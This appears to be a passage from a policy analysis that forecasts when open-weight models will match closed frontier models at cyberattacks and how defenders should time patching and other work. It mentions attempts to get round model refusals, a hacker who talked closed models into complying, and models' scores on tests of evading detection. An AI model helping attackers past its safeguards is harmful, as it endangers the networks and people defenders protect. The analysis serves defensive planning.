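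The chief executive of Z.ai, who had better information than most forecasters, told Elon Musk in late June that the company's GLM models would reach Mythos class before the first quarter of 2027, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *China's answer to Claude's Fable 5 comes top*. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 about seven weeks later, and Nathan Lambert judged that it had reached Mythos Preview's level. If so, the forecast was more than four months too late. GLM-5.3 was still five points short on Epoch AI's cyber index, however, so the forecast could still be considered open. The chief executive gave a deadline rather than a most likely date, and executives have good reason to promise dates their companies can beat. Planners should treat such statements as the late end of a range.

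### Projecting GPT-6 Astra forward

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the next large jump to plan for. It solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, in every run it completed, while Kimi K3.1 Pro failed all twelve of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra had appeared by September 2026, and counting from then gives these dates:

| Lag | Where the lag comes from | Matching open weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3½ months | Kimi K3's first complete attack | Around the turn of the year |
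| 4 to 7 months | AISI's 2026 estimate | January to April 2027 |
| 10 months | AISI's longest lag from 2025 | July 2027 |

Faisal reports that AISI thinks open-weight models will probably match today's closed frontier during 2027. That fits the table but allows for a longer lag, about 15 months if the match comes in December 2027. The early dates more plausibly describe when an open-weight model first succeeds than when it succeeds as dependably as GPT-6 Astra did, so a company that fears a determined attacker may have a few more months.

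AISI published its results on 1 December, about a month before the early end of the range. Any three-month job that had to be finished by January should have started in October. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", Constantin reports.

A planner also has to state carefully what GPT-6 Astra showed. OpenAI gives its highest hacking rating, Critical, to a model that can do either of two things. One is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help. The other is to plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that GPT-6 Astra is at the Critical level.

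Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on tests of evading detection, compared with 51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had no security team watching Zero Energy, so its results don't contradict Irregular's. The January date therefore applies to well-configured networks that nobody is watching. Networks with an alert security team have no starting date yet to add a lag to.

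Cost is unlikely to deter criminals once the weights are released. The fastest successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra, the model's successor, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Open-weight models have usually been cheaper than the closed models they matched.

### Planning by the average or by the short end

An average lag of seven months would have been almost exactly right for Kimi K3.1 Pro but more than three months too long for Kimi K3. About half of all matches come sooner than the average, so defenders who plan by it will be late for those.

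How far to move towards the short end depends on the cost of being wrong in each direction. Suppose that each month of being late costs L and each month of being early costs E. Total expected cost is lowest at the date when one more month of waiting would add as much risk as it saves in money:

> chance that attackers already have the capability on the planned date = E ÷ (E + L)

If the lag is equally likely to fall anywhere from 4 to 10 months, this gives:

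| Cost of a late month compared with an early one | Accepted chance of being late | Planning horizon |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 7 months |
| 3 times as much | 25% | 5.5 months |
| 9 times as much | 10% | 4.6 months |

A hospital that would have to cancel operations after an attack should plan around the short end of the lag range. An insurer estimating losses across thousands of clients can use the average lag, because early and late errors partly cancel out. The average also suits defences that are expensive to run, such as extra night staff, because starting three months too soon means paying for three months of shifts that aren't yet needed.

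The lag can be shorter than the low end of the range, which is the end that matters most. The estimate gave equal chances to any lag between 4 and 10 months, but Kimi K3's first complete attack came after about 3.6 months. When a range is based on only a few past models, the next one will often fall outside it.

Another weakness of planning by the short end is that it leaves no break between emergencies. Anyone who declared a four-month emergency after each major closed release would have had one from April to August for Mythos Preview, June to October for Mythos 5, September to January for GPT-6 Astra, and November to March for GPT-6.2 Astra. Staff can't treat a whole year as an emergency, so at the current pace of releases, the short end is a better reason to patch faster permanently than to run a series of dated sprints.

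### A calendar date or a trigger

Defenders can commit to finishing by a set date or to acting when a trigger occurs, such as the release of an open-weight model that passes a chosen test. A trigger avoids early spending if no such model is released, for instance because China refuses an export licence.

However, a trigger leaves defenders very little time. In 2026 Moonshot and Z.ai sold hosted access for 11 to 14 days before the weights were due. In two weeks, defenders can take unneeded systems off the internet and install overdue patches. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that these are also the NCSC's priorities after the Zero Energy results, and that the agency wants organisations to patch within hours. Two weeks is far too short to replace a login system or divide up a network.

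Defenders would lose even that time if they waited for official test results. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, published the joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. But AISI published its results for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 8 December, 33 days after that model's weights came out. An organisation can avoid such a delay by starting work when a company announces a strong model and promises its weights, though it will sometimes act on a false alarm.

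Reports of attacks are an even worse trigger because they come late. On 3 November Martin wrote that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the flood of newly found vulnerabilities. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise that had begun in September, so anyone waiting for such reports would have acted more than two months after the rise began.

A trigger can also be tied to the wrong event. One tied only to new models would not have fired when the ARTEX harness was released in July, although ARTEX made existing models much more useful to attackers. It also wouldn't fire if someone stole a model's weights and kept quiet. A calendar date at least gives defenders a deadline even if they miss such events.

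Slow work needs a calendar date near the short end of the range, because no trigger gives enough notice for it. Quick work can wait for a trigger if someone has rehearsed it. If the trigger comes before the calendar date, as it would have with Kimi K3's launch in July, the remaining slow work should shift to the systems most exposed to attack.

### When past lags may mislead

AISI had warned that its July estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the spring's jumps. The Decoder gave a reason they might not, since safeguards keep advanced hacking out of the answers that open-weight developers can copy. Open-weight models then made much of the jump anyway, within AISI's usual range or sooner. That counts against the warning, but it is only one jump, and GPT-6 Astra's jump may be harder to repeat. If the research-like approach it took on Zero Energy needs a much larger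 base model, open-weight developers can't add it with two months of further training, which is how Z.ai made its gains with GLM-5.3. It therefore makes sense to extend the late end of the range beyond July 2027 and leave the early end unchanged, because the 2026 forecasts mostly erred by predicting slower progress than occurred.

An open-weight model that matches a closed model's score may also give novices more or less help than the closed model did. It may help them less if it is less reliable, because novices are bad at noticing when a model goes wrong. Uren wrote in June that open-weight models sped up the work of expert users but could not yet run fully automated campaigns on request. An open-weight model may help novices more if it refuses fewer requests. Mythos 5's safeguards would hold a criminal back, while Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing in AISI's tests. A trial that gave both models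 to novices, with the closed model's safeguards on, would show which effect is larger.

Few petty criminals can run the largest open-weight models themselves, so the finding may not apply to them until a smaller model has the same ability or an unmonitored host offers a large one.

### If criminals already have access

Uren argues that routine hacking no longer needs frontier models and that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". Uren says governments should instead prepare for everyone to have a model as good as Mythos 5 on their own desk. Martin reports the NCSC's view that the tools used in autumn 2026 gave a typical attacker no new capability, which partly supports Uren's argument.

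The objection is right about routine hacking. That capability has already spread, so the date has passed, and a lag calculation only gives defenders an excuse to wait. But Uren recommends preparing, and people who have to prepare for many things need to know which will come first. In December 2026, criminals could break into poorly maintained networks, but they had no open-weight model that could do what GPT-6 Astra did on Zero Energy.

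Criminals might try to use GPT-6 Astra itself, but that has become harder. OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests with prompts designed to get round refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried three times would get at least one answer 79% of the time from GPT-5.6 Sol and 23% of the time from GPT-6 Astra. Real attempts aren't independent, since a prompt that fails once will often fail again. A complete attack also takes many requests, and OpenAI refuses a wider range of them from accounts it considers risky.

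Better safeguards on closed models make the lag matter more. When the Addis Ababa hacker could talk closed models into almost anything, an equally capable open-weight model changed little for someone like him. If closed models now refuse most such requests, low-skilled criminals will gain the ability when someone publishes equivalent open weights.

### What developers count as already available

Most large AI companies have published safety frameworks, which Zhang describes as sets of if-then commitments. If a model crosses a threshold of ability, the company must add certain safeguards or restrict access. Nearly all the frameworks set thresholds for hacking. OpenAI defines its Critical threshold by what the model can do, regardless of what else attackers could use.

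Many risk analyses also rely on marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to what people could already do. OpenAI, for example, tested for this in biology before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Zhang reports that the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. The leading open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI still concluded that publishing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities.

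How much Kimi K3.1 Pro's release added to attackers' abilities depends heavily on the baseline. Moonshot justified the release by comparing the model with closed models already on public sale, and against those it added little. But a petty criminal can't use a closed model without its safeguards, so the fair baseline for that person is the best open-weight model already out. Against that baseline, Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have added little to exploit writing, because DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was already about as good at it. It added a good deal to the ability to attack whole companies, since it was the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level on simulated networks, according to AISI.

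Attacker profiles help here because attackers have different baselines. A state agency may already have a stolen or privately built equivalent, in which case publication gives it almost nothing, while a lone criminal gains the full difference between the new weights and the old ones. An open-weight developer has to choose the right profile before release because it can't withdraw the weights afterward. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger's warning that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A low score on a profile's chosen test is therefore a weaker reason to publish than a high score is to hold back.

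Measuring marginal risk one release at a time can also hide a large total increase. If ten developers in turn each publish a model slightly better than the last, each can truthfully report a small addition, even though criminals have far more capable models at the end of the year than at the start. Comparing each release with the best open weights available at a fixed earlier date, such as a year before, would show the total increase.

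Once an open-weight model matches a closed model's hacking ability, the closed model's refusals protect fewer people but still obstruct defenders, such as the investigators at Hugging Face. This is a reasonable argument for relaxing safeguards on that ability, but it depends on how reliable the open-weight model is. If the open-weight model completes an attack in one of ten runs and the closed model completes it every time, relaxing the closed model's safeguards would give criminals a reliable tool before open-weight models do.
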